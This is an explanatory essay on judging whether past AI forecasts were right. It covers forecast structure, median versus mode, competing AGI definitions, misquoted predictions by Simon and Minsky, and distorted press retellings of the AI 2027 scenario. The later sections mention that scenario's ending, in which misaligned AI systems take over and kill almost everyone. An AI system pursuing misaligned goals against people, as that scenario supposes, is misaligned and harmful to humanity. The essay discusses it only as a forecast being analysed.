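# How to judge whether a past prediction about AI was right

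## What are the parts of a prediction?

Researchers, company heads and critics have been predicting the course of artificial intelligence (AI) since the first computers were built in the mid-twentieth century. Some of their predictions name a task and a year, while others give only a general direction. Writers now cite the old predictions mostly as evidence about new ones, arguing that if the early enthusiasts or doubters were wrong, their counterparts today may be too. These arguments depend on whether the earlier prediction was right, but two people who agree about everything that happened afterwards can still disagree about that because they have checked different claims.

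Two forecasts from outside AI show the problem. In 1978 a forecaster predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in registered employment in 1990, and the true figure was 58.5%. A later study of old forecasts marked this one incorrect because its analysts read it as a claim about when employment would first reach that level. Employment had reached 55% in 1985, which was too early for the study's tolerance. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought it more reasonable to call the forecast nearly correct (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019). The same method produced an odder result for a 1975 forecast of which antennas the deep-space stations on Earth would have in 1985. The analysts recorded an error of 13 years because the antennas were already there in 1972.

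### Event, horizon, condition, confidence

The invented prediction "If funding holds, AI will probably translate as well as professionals by 2030" has four parts. The event is AI translating as well as professionals. The horizon, the date or period by which the forecaster expects the event, is 2030. The condition, which must be met for the forecast to apply, is that funding holds. "Probably" gives the confidence, and it is also a hedge, a word that weakens the claim.

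Suppose that governments and companies cut AI funding heavily in 2028, and that machines match professional translators in 2032. Here is how we would judge the prediction against that outcome as we remove parts of the sentence one at a time, as people do when they shorten a quotation.

| What is left of the sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| If funding holds, AI will probably translate as well as professionals by 2030 | None: the condition failed |
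| AI will probably translate as well as professionals by 2030 | A miss, though the forecaster had left room for one |
| AI will translate as well as professionals by 2030 | A plain miss |
| AI will translate as well as professionals | True, from 2032 |
| AI will translate | True before anyone wrote it |

In real forecasts, the event tends to be the hardest part to judge. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. Research into the year 2000 can't settle this, because the phrase doesn't specify an event. By contrast, anyone with the measurements can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

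"As well as professionals" falls between the two. It doesn't specify which languages and texts the forecaster meant, or who compares the results. The choice of human rival also matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which one milestone is labeled "Translate text (vs. fluent amateur)". A machine could reach that milestone without translating as well as the professionals in the invented prediction. Turning loose wording into a test that different observers would apply in the same way is called operationalization. A grader who skips this step is judging a personal interpretation of the prediction.

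Conditions are easier to account for when the forecaster writes them down. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" before asking them when machines would outdo people at every task. Many forecasters presumably assume something similar without saying so.

As for confidence, ordinary words carry it badly. Muehlhauser repeats a story from 1961, when the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said that he had meant odds of three to one against. Kennedy took them to be a good deal more hopeful. The same gap opens between a forecaster and a grader decades apart, and it affects the verdict on a whole career as well as on a sentence: if half of someone's predictions come true, that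 is a poor result for a person who claimed 90% confidence in each and a good one for a person who claimed 50%. (Numerical probabilities allow exact scores, by methods that need their own treatment.)

### A record with six entries

A grader can guard against most of these problems by filling in a short record for each prediction: the original words and their source, the event, the horizon, the conditions, the confidence, and finally the verdict. Below are the records for the Canadian forecast and the best-known result of the 2023 survey.

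| Entry | Canadian employment, 1978 | AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Original words and source | "55.2% of women aged 15 - 64 will be registered as employed"; from a later spreadsheet, possibly a paraphrase | A 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047; Grace and colleagues |
| Event | The employment share has about this value in the named year | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
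| Horizon | 1990 | 2047 |
| Conditions | None stated | Science continues without major disruption |
| Confidence | None stated | 50% |
| Verdict | Close: the share was 3.3 points higher | Not yet due |

The first five entries should be complete before the sixth, because someone who already knows the outcome can easily pick the reading that gives the verdict they wanted. "None stated" is a proper entry, and better than a guess. The verdict should also name the data behind it, because even a precise forecast is hard to check against poor records. For example, a 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The analysts who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

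### Median and mode

Many AI forecasts reach the public as a single year, and the horizon entry then needs a note on what kind of year it is. Suppose a forecaster spreads the chance of some event over the future like this:

| Year | Chance that the event first happens then | Chance that it has happened by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
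| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 | 8% | 63% |
| 2032 | 7% | 70% |
| 2033–2040 | 18% | 88% |
| After 2040, or never | 12% | |

The mode is the most likely year, here 2028. The median is the date that the event is equally likely to come before or after. It falls in 2030, when the running total of the probabilities passes 50%. If the event happens in 2031, a critic who knows only the mode will say the forecast was off by three years, even though the forecaster gave a 70% chance that the event would come after 2028.

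The two years differ because the distribution is skewed, with a long tail of late dates. Forecasts of AI often have this shape, since an event can arrive much later than expected but only a little sooner. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* puts the 2023 survey's forecast at a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. The 20% date is 16 years before the median, and the 80% date is 63 years after it.

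A mix-up of this kind appeared in newspapers around the start of 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, and several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, reported that the group had since pushed its dates back. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group objected that reporters had compared its old mode with newer figures based on medians. The newspapers were right that the dates had moved later. But the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, a shift of between two and three years. The shift looks like nearly four years if it is measured from the 2027 in the scenario's title.

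Those figures are from early 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November 2026 update from the same group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a runaway speed-up in which AI systems improve AI. Kokotajlo's medians were for a different event, and a reader can't tell from the title alone whether 2027 is a mode or a median. A grader who added it to the earlier series without a note would repeat the reporters' mistake.

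### Human-level AI and AGI

Kokotajlo's medians are dates for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term usually means a single system that can do a broad range of intellectual work at about the human level or above, but people differ widely on how capable the system must be. The AI Futures Project uses a demanding definition, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. However, its list of Kokotajlo's past AGI medians draws on statements about other events. The November 2020 entry comes from a remark about when a "point of no return" would arrive, and the November 2023 entry from an estimate of when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. The 2018 entry, a median of 2070, is a guess based on the 30% chance he gave to human-machine parity by 2040. The AI Futures Project discloses all of this, and the list is still useful as a rough record of how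 his view changed, but it would be a poor basis for judging any single year's entry.

"Human-level AI" is just as vague. It can mean a machine that does roughly what people can do intellectually, but the same group of experts can give forecasts decades apart under two careful definitions of "roughly". Grace and colleagues asked some questions about tasks and others about jobs. The task version, high-level machine intelligence, requires that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The job version, full automation of labor, requires the same for every occupation. Both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Respondents gave the first a 50% chance by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116.

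This is strange, as the researchers point out. Jobs seem to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every job, or nearly every job. The researchers do not know what explains the gap. Part of it may come from the order of the questions, since people asked about full automation had first thought about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver. Also, only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed. The gap persisted in the next round of the survey, which was answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that round, gives 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations.

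So a journalist could write that AI researchers expect human-level AI by the 2040s, or that they expect it around the end of the century or later, and cite the same survey series for either. AI Impacts finds that writers have reported the earlier date, which comes from the question about tasks, far more widely than the later one, which comes from the question about jobs. Surveys can also define the same term differently. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a survey that asked the public how likely high-level machine intelligence was within 10, 20 and 50 years, but defined it more loosely than the survey AI researchers had answered in 2016.

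By the autumn of 2026, whether AGI already existed could depend on how it was defined. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era, according to a Bloomberg report that Insider.gr relayed in September 2026. In October, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that about 22% said it already existed and about 4% said nobody could build it. The sample is small and is weak evidence about the field as a whole. But a forecast of "AGI by 2026" with no definition would be right according to some of these researchers and wrong according to others, and the forecaster could side with whichever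 group was convenient.

### True, reasonable, skilful

A completed record settles whether a forecast was true. People often also want it to settle whether the forecaster had good reasons and whether anyone should listen to them next time.

Whether a forecast was reasonable depends on the evidence the forecaster had at the time. It is reasonable to predict that a fair die will not land on six, even if it then does, and someone who predicted the six was right without any grounds. The evidence behind an AI forecast is harder to reconstruct, and a forecaster's later change of mind does not by itself show that the original forecast was unreasonable. Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, had a median of 2060 for AGI in 2021. In July 2022 he moved it to about 2050, writing that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Those results count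 against his earlier expectations about the benchmarks, but they do not show that 2060 was a foolish median in 2021, before he had seen them. A critic who thinks it was needs to point to something he could have known then.

Skill is harder still to establish, because a forecast can be true and reasonable without showing any. Muehlhauser gives the example of predicting that in ten years the world will hold more than five billion people. A forecaster can also look perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often things happen, by repeatedly giving 50% to heads on a fair coin. To find skill, a grader has to compare the forecasts with what some simple method would have produced at the time, such as extending the existing trend in a straight line or polling broadly educated people. In his long study of political experts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock used random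 guessing as a comparison. His questions came with fixed sets of answers, so he knew that a random guesser would be right half the time with two options and a third of the time with three.

Old AI predictions rarely come with anything like this. If the invented translation forecast had come true, how much credit its author deserved would depend on whether an ordinary extrapolation from the same year also pointed to 2030, and on how many other forecasts the author had made and abandoned. A grader also can't rank people by their scores alone when they forecast different things. Weather forecasters may well score better than people who forecast rare disasters, perhaps only because they have more data.

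## What did the early AI forecasters actually say?

The most often quoted AI predictions date from 1955 to 1970, when a few founders of the field thought that machines with human-level abilities might be only a couple of decades away. People usually cite these predictions as evidence that AI forecasters are too optimistic. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) found the originals of many of them and read them in context. He thought the optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that writers commonly exaggerate some of the best-known examples. The exaggeration usually occurs in the first entry of the record, which gives the original words and their source.

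### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, later won the Nobel prize in economics. According to an online scorecard, AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, he predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". The scorecard gives 1985 as the due date and marks the prediction incorrect, because no machine in 1985 could do arbitrary human work. American Heritage (2001), a popular history magazine, put the date in the prediction itself, writing that Simon had expected such machines "by 1985".

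Simon wrote the sentence in 1960, so its twenty-year forecast ended in 1980. The scorecard's date comes from Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), a short book that reprinted the sentence. The reprint shows at most that Simon had not withdrawn the forecast, and it doesn't extend the deadline. He was wrong either way, since no machine could do arbitrary human work in 1980 either, but using the later date would add a five-year error to any measurement of how far off early forecasts were. Confusingly, Simon also wrote a paper in 1960 describing how companies would run in 1985, which Langlois (2002) discusses in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*.

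AGIRecord's version also capitalizes "Machines", as if it were the first word of the sentence. The original sentence begins "Technologically, as I have argued earlier", and Simon contrasts it with a later sentence that begins "Economically". He was explaining how people and machines would divide up work according to comparative advantage, under which each task goes to whoever is relatively best at it. He expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve handling rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

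Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon was forecasting anything like high-level machine intelligence, given that Simon expected people to keep an advantage over machines in many areas. This isn't a good reason, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job even when the machine is better at it. In Langlois's example, one person is better than another at both management and secretarial work, but it may still make economic sense to give the second person all the secretarial work. The same principle applies when one of the two is a machine, as these invented figures show.

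| | Invoices processed in an hour | Plots of rough ground leveled in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 4 |
| Person | 5 | 2 |

The machine is better at both jobs. Suppose a firm has one machine and one worker for an hour, and needs two plots leveled. If the machine does the leveling, that takes half its hour. It processes 50 invoices in the other half while the worker processes 5, for a total of 55. If the worker does the leveling, the machine can spend the whole hour on invoices and process 100. So the firm gives the worker the leveling job, even though the machine is twice as fast at it.

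Simon could therefore believe both that people would still be driving earth-movers in 1980 and that a machine would be able to drive them. The word "Technologically" suggests that he did. So does the 1957 talk that included his ten-year forecast for computer chess. In it, he said that machines would "in a visible future" be able to handle as wide a range of problems as human minds had dealt with. In context, his technical claim is about as bold as it looks in the short version.

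Muehlhauser's reading still has some merit. In Grace and colleagues' survey, high-level machine intelligence has to be both better and cheaper than human workers. Simon expected employers to keep paying people for certain jobs, which they would be unlikely to do if machines did those jobs more cheaply. He was therefore forecasting that by 1980 machines could do any job at some price, which falls short of the survey's definition, and even that forecast was wrong.

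The passage therefore needs two records.

| Entry | Technical claim | Economic claim |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Machines are capable of any work that people can do | People keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and some personal services |
| Horizon | 1980 | About 1980 |
| Conditions | None stated | None stated |
| Confidence | None stated | None stated |
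| Verdict | A miss | Largely right, though partly for another reason |

Langlois thinks Simon's economic predictions of 1960 "hold up remarkably well", unlike his better-known ones about progress in AI. Langlois is a sympathetic judge, because he builds his own theory of work on Simon's. It is also hard to give Simon full credit, because people did keep the jobs he expected them to keep, but often for a different reason. He thought machines would be too expensive, when in many cases no machine could do the work at any price.

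### One summer at Dartmouth

In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote the proposal for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field of AI its name. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then "reserved for humans", and improve themselves. They predicted "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems if a hand-picked group of scientists worked together for a summer. In a popular but exaggerated version of this prediction, the founders expected to solve AI in a single summer. For the workshop's fiftieth anniversary, the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's quoted the opening of the proposal.

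A significant advance on one problem from the list would have been enough to make this forecast true. The forecast is so modest that it is hard to score, because the proposal doesn't say what makes an advance significant, and almost any able group can point to some progress after a summer's work. It is also conditional on the selected group working together for the summer, so a grader would have to check whether that happened.

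The proposal was ambitious in its choice of topics. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that the organizers each added a work plan of their own, and that an addendum from Allen Newell and Simon added chess and proving mathematical theorems. There were then only a handful of digital computers in the world. McCarthy may well have hoped for more than the proposal promised. Muehlhauser repeats a report that at a conference in 2006 McCarthy said the workshop had not lived up to his expectations, mainly because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought. That is some evidence of his hopes, as he remembered them fifty years later, but the proposal itself promised only "a significant advance", not a solution to AI by September.

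### Minsky in his own words

Nobody disputes that Minsky, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made at least two forecasts in the 1960s. In 1961, when he was 33, he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". The "may" is a hedge, and a lifetime is a long horizon, since Minsky lived until 2016.

He was much firmer in 1967. American Heritage reports him as saying that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Those are his words, but the magazine left out the middle of the sentence, in which he said he was convinced that "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". That clause is the only indication of what "substantially solved" would mean. With it, a grader can at least go through the main things people do with their minds and check which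 of them machines could do, allowing for some exceptions because he said "few".

A generation is usually twenty to thirty years, so the forecast fell due between 1987 and 1997. It failed, even allowing for the exceptions it made. A judge at an annual contest in the 1990s for programs that imitate human conversation wrote in the American Heritage article that a couple of questions were always enough to tell the programs from the people. Ordinary conversation is too large a compartment of intellect to count as one of the exceptions. Researchers were also still looking for a way to give machines common sense, and one company was trying to do it by typing in millions of facts and rules.

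### Minsky in Life

Minsky's more famous prediction came three years later and is far more extreme. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Then it would begin to educate itself, and within months it would reach the level of a genius. The machine should therefore have existed by 1978.

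Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser quotes two histories of AI that describe his response. Crevier wrote in 1993 that Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. McCorduck mentioned a long rebuttal in the 2004 edition of the other history. In an interview published in a 1997 book, Minsky called the quotation "made up".

A denial alone isn't enough to discredit an interview, because any forecaster could disown an embarrassing one. But there are other reasons to distrust this article. In its opening, Darrach says he watched the robot roll down a corridor at about four miles an hour, look into one room after another, and then push a ramp up to a platform so that it could climb up and knock off a block. Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge of the robot, told McCorduck that the laboratory had been switching computer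 systems during the whole visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". He also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

Raphael had a motive too, since the article had embarrassed his laboratory. But some of its mistakes can be confirmed without relying on him. The article misspells the robot's name, Shakey, as "Shaky" throughout, and it calls Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, "Ronald Turing". It also claims that with the right equipment the robot could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth, although according to Crevier the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

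Darrach wrote that he had checked Minsky's prophecy with other AI researchers, whom he didn't name. He said many of them thought the timetable a little wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common reply. Muehlhauser reports a survey from two years later that gives a rough check. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field when they expected machines with adult human intelligence, and 27% chose 20 years or less while 42% chose more than 50. This doesn't contradict Darrach outright, because a reporter could hear "15 years" many times from a quarter of the field, but it suggests that the people he quoted were relatively optimistic.

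The quotation is also hard to reconcile with what Minsky was writing at the time. In 1967 his forecast for the field was a generation, so a maximum of eight years in 1970 would have been a drastic change of mind. He may also have been careful with the press. Electronics (1967), a trade magazine, noted that he generally avoided the word "robot" because of its sensational associations and preferred to call his own project a "visually controlled manipulator". This is weak evidence, since people can avoid a word and still make rash forecasts.

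Minsky's later account of his views is less reliable than his denial. In the 1997 interview he said that around 1970 he had believed in "realism", which he explained with McCarthy's line that, with hard work, an intelligent system would arrive in four to four hundred years. The earliest uses of this line that Muehlhauser found were from 1977 for McCarthy, who said "five to 500 years", and from 1981 for Minsky. By then the optimism of the 1960s had visibly failed. The range also doesn't fit what Minsky published in 1967, because it allows for four hundred years and he was then "convinced" that a generation would be enough. He seems to have remembered himself as more cautious than he was. This doesn't much weaken his denial, because by Crevier's account he made it as soon as the article came out, when he didn't have to rely on decades-old memories.

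So nobody should score the Life quotation as a forecast by Minsky. He may have said something like it with qualifications that Darrach dropped. His letter might show exactly what he objected to, but in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy. The sentence from 1967 is an example of Minsky's overconfidence that doesn't have these problems.

### Rosenblatt's sponsor and Dreyfus's critics

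Another much-quoted report, in the New York Times in July 1958, described the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed to learn from examples. In the report's best-known sentence, the newspaper said that the US Navy, which was paying for the research, expected a future machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. The sentence gives no date, and writers often treat it as Rosenblatt's promise. To hold him to that forecast, a grader would need to find it in his own papers or in a record of what he told reporters.

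Sceptics get misquoted as well. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He pointed out that the chess programs of the time played badly, despite researchers' claims for them. In 1967 a new MIT program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus himself, and some AI researchers treated the game as a refutation. It would have been one if he had said that no computer could ever play decent chess, but he was describing how programs played in 1965, and a later program couldn't make that description false.

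The phrase "digital computer" is harder to deal with, because Dreyfus was partly to blame here. Muehlhauser found that he often called something impossible for a digital computer, although other parts of the report make clear that he meant one running the kind of program researchers were then writing, which applied explicit rules to symbols. Read literally, Dreyfus was wrong, since digital computers now do things he said they couldn't, such as recognize faces and translate languages. His narrower claim, that the methods of the 1960s would not achieve these things, has held up much better.

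People often used the words that loosely at the time. Shannon, famous for his mathematical theory of information, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need "a different type of computer than any we have today". Dreyfus's critics could still have understood what he meant. Muehlhauser says that AI researchers hardly answered the report, and that when they did, they often misstated it in ways anyone could detect by checking the original. Before reading the report, Muehlhauser had expected to side with the researchers, but afterwards he thought Dreyfus was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He published this as an impression, without the detailed argument, so it carries less weight than his work on the quotations.

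Simon's and Dreyfus's predictions should both be read in context, even though the context helps Dreyfus a good deal and Simon only a little. It would be unfair to read Dreyfus's "digital computer" in context but not Simon's "any work that a man can do", or the other way round.

### A ranking of sources

These cases suggest an order in which to trust sources for a forecaster's words.

| Source | Example | What a grader can do with it |
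|---|---|---|
| Written by the forecaster | Simon in 1960, Minsky in 1967, Dreyfus in 1965 | Score the exact words, after reading the text around them |
| Recorded | The 1961 panel discussion with Shannon, Minsky and McCarthy | Score the words, allowing for the fact that people speak less carefully than they write |
| Reported by someone else | The New York Times on the perceptron | Score only what the report attributes to the forecaster, and say who reported it |
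| Disputed | Life on Minsky | Leave it out of the forecaster's record |

The panel discussion shows the value of a full record. In the published text, Muehlhauser found that Minsky began a remark with "Although I doubt it" and then said that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas" if only it had more memory. That claim sounds absurd now and would be tempting to quote on its own. In the same discussion, Minsky offered to bet that the 704 could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. He gave no deadline, and John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, asked him how long they would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. A reporter's one-paragraph summary could easily have left out both Minsky's doubt and Pierce's question.

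Some sources belong lower in the table than they first appear to. In 1960 J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, passed on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. His paper is only a report of that forecast. He himself thought the years before machines could manage alone might number ten or five hundred, and would be the most creative in history. Memories also count as reports, including a forecaster's memories of his own opinions. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. If so, McCarthy's 1977 estimate of "five to 500 years" came after a much bolder plan, but showing that would require a document from 1963.

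A high place in the table means only that the forecaster really said or wrote the words, not that the forecast was sensible or clear. The Dartmouth proposal, for example, is a written source of the best kind, but its main prediction is almost impossible to score.

A source belongs in the last row when the forecaster denies the report and there is some independent reason to doubt it. For the *Life* article, the reasons were Raphael's testimony and the article's errors. If a forecaster denies saying something that is on tape, the tape is better evidence than the denial.

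### Tracing a quotation back

American Heritage credits Minsky with a follow-up to his 1967 prediction: "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." It has a date, an event of sorts and a famous name, so it could easily end up on a list of failed forecasts.

Checking a quotation starts with its exact words, the year attached to it and any source the writer gives. Here the writer gives none. The next step is to search for the most unusual phrase, which later writers are least likely to have altered. In this case that is "keep us as pets", and it leads to a 1970 Life article in which Darrach has Minsky saying of computers that had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The Life version doesn't mention ten years, depends on computers taking over first, and says "might" where American Heritage has a flat statement. It even suggests the opposite, since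 in Life being kept as pets is the lucky outcome, and in American Heritage people won't get even that.

After tracing a quotation to a book or paper, the grader should check for an earlier edition, because reprints lead to mistakes like the one about Simon's deadline. Reprints are still useful because they are often easier to find than the original. The bibliography of *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, for instance, dates the Dartmouth proposal to August 31, 1955, and lists a 2006 reprint in AI Magazine. The grader should then read at least the whole paragraph around the quotation. That was enough to recover the word "Technologically" in Simon's prediction, but the explanation of "digital computer" was elsewhere in Dreyfus's report.

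Even careful transcriptions can contain slips. Muehlhauser's copy of the Life quotation has "able to educate itself" where the magazine has "begin to educate itself". A web page called *This week in The History of AI* drops the "from" before "three to eight years" and renames the robot "Shakey the Dog". These slips don't change the forecast, but they can indicate which version a later writer copied, which helps when the original is hard to find.

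The last step is to check whether the speaker protested or corrected the quotation. The remark about pets comes from the article that Minsky denounced. McCorduck, as quoted by Muehlhauser, writes that he denied "quotations" in the plural but doesn't list which ones. Minsky could have made a similar remark on another occasion, with the ten years included. Until someone finds it, the entry for the original words should read "No source found for the ten-year version; nearest match in Life, 1970, disputed," and the verdict should stay blank.

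## How do forecasts change when they are retold?

Nobody can show that Minsky made the prediction attributed to him in *Life*. A retelling can also be wrong when every number in it has a good source. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. Both years came from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded. But 2027 had been his mode, not his median. The year 2034 appears to be a date for superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at virtually every intellectual task), and it came from a computer model that used a colleague's assumptions. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by less than three years.

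Anyone who searched the group's publications for 2027 or 2034 would find it and might stop there. To catch the mistake, a grader has to check what each number measured and whose forecast it was.

### Common changes

The simplest change is to drop a hedge or a condition. The headline of The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, from January 2026, adds that an "expert warns" of this in a "doom timeline". The expert, Oxford AI safety researcher Fazl Barez, had told the newspaper that AI could "potentially" be the last technology if people don't figure out how to make it safe. The headline kept "could" but dropped "potentially" and the condition. It also made Barez sound like an author of the timeline, but the AI Futures Project produced it, and Barez told the newspaper he didn't agree with it.

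Praise for a forecast can also lose its qualifications when it is retold. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of the next five years of AI. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by his co-author Scott Alexander, says of it, "He got it all right." The next sentence begins "Okay, not literally all", and Alexander then lists some misses. For example, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than in 2025, as Kokotajlo had forecast. Someone who quoted only the first sentence would give the impression that a good forecast had no errors.

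Retellings also commonly cut a range down to one date. At the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo put a 9% chance on things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance on there being no AGI even in 2050. His colleague Eli Lifland gave an even wider range for an automated coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. In its headline about the same forecasts, the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left" for humanity.

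When writers do pick one date, they often don't say what kind of estimate it is. Capacity, a trade news site, described 2027 as "a central estimate" in the scenario *AI 2027*. Most readers would take that to mean something like a median, but the authors' medians were all later than 2027. In November 2026, Patel wrote in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Further down, he wrote that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". Kokotajlo may well have expected that, but the first statement doesn't imply it, because a forecaster could exceed 50% by giving 30% to 2027 and 25% to 2028.

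### A scenario or a prediction?

A scenario describes one way the future could go, usually in far more detail than a plain forecast. That detail makes the story as a whole unlikely. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten come true is only about 11%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland said the team had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. For instance, they had to give the AIs a particular set of goals, and he recalled thinking that the ones they chose had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

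*AI 2027* is a scenario with two endings. Humanity survives in one, and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030 in the other. Retellings often present it as a prophecy. The presenter of one video said that it "predicts the extinction of the human race", though the presenter added "Unless we make different choices". The business magazine Inc ran an article whose title began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". That title attached the extinction to the year when, in the scenario, AI begins to improve itself explosively.

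The extinction that the reporters described was in the original forecast. An interviewer pointed out to Lifland that the authors considered the darker ending more likely, and he didn't dispute it. He said they had written a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were.

*AI 2027* was also meant as a forecast, so calling it only a story would be just as misleading. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called it their "best guess" and wrote: "Our goal is predictive accuracy." They also hoped that concrete predictions would make it possible to judge years later who had been right. According to Lifland, the team tried to write down what they thought most likely on the most important points, such as the timing, the misalignment of the AIs and the involvement of governments, but often just had to choose something for the small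 details. A grader can therefore hold them to the important points and should give little weight to the small details.

The group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has a similar title but a different purpose. As Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize Kokotajlo's view, Plan A is a proposal and "not a prediction of what will happen". If the world in 2040 looks nothing like Plan A, that will be very weak evidence about his skill as a forecaster.

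### The "delayed" timeline

The reports of January 2026, which followed the release of a new forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, combined several of these changes. The best known, in the Guardian, was headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The headline keeps the hedge "possible", but it implies that a single expert had a timeline for the destruction of humanity and had now pushed it back. The new model gave dates for automated coding, AGI and superintelligence but, as the Independent reported, no date for AI taking over from people.

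When the team began writing the original scenario, Kokotajlo's median was 2027. By the time they published, it had slipped to 2028, partly because of Lifland's modeling. Alexander told readers so that day, in a post subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode and that other members of the team, including himself, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean there was only about a one-in-five chance of events moving that fast or faster.

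AI Futures Project then released its new model at the end of December. Visitors to the model's website could enter their own assumptions and see the resulting dates. *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that data support only some of these assumptions and the rest are intuitive guesses. One assumption that matters a lot is how fast the length of the tasks AI can do will grow. On Kokotajlo's settings, the growth rate rises over time and automated coding arrives in 2029. With steady exponential growth and his other settings unchanged, it would arrive in 2034.

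The website's default settings were originally Lifland's, which gave later dates than Kokotajlo's. A note at the top left identified them as Lifland's, but the AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all implied that the dates shown were Kokotajlo's view. The group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

Lifland's own forecasts also differed somewhat from the model's. He thought the model probably contained mistakes and took too little account of possible data shortages, so he moved its median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032. For AGI, however, his date was about a year and a half earlier than the model's.

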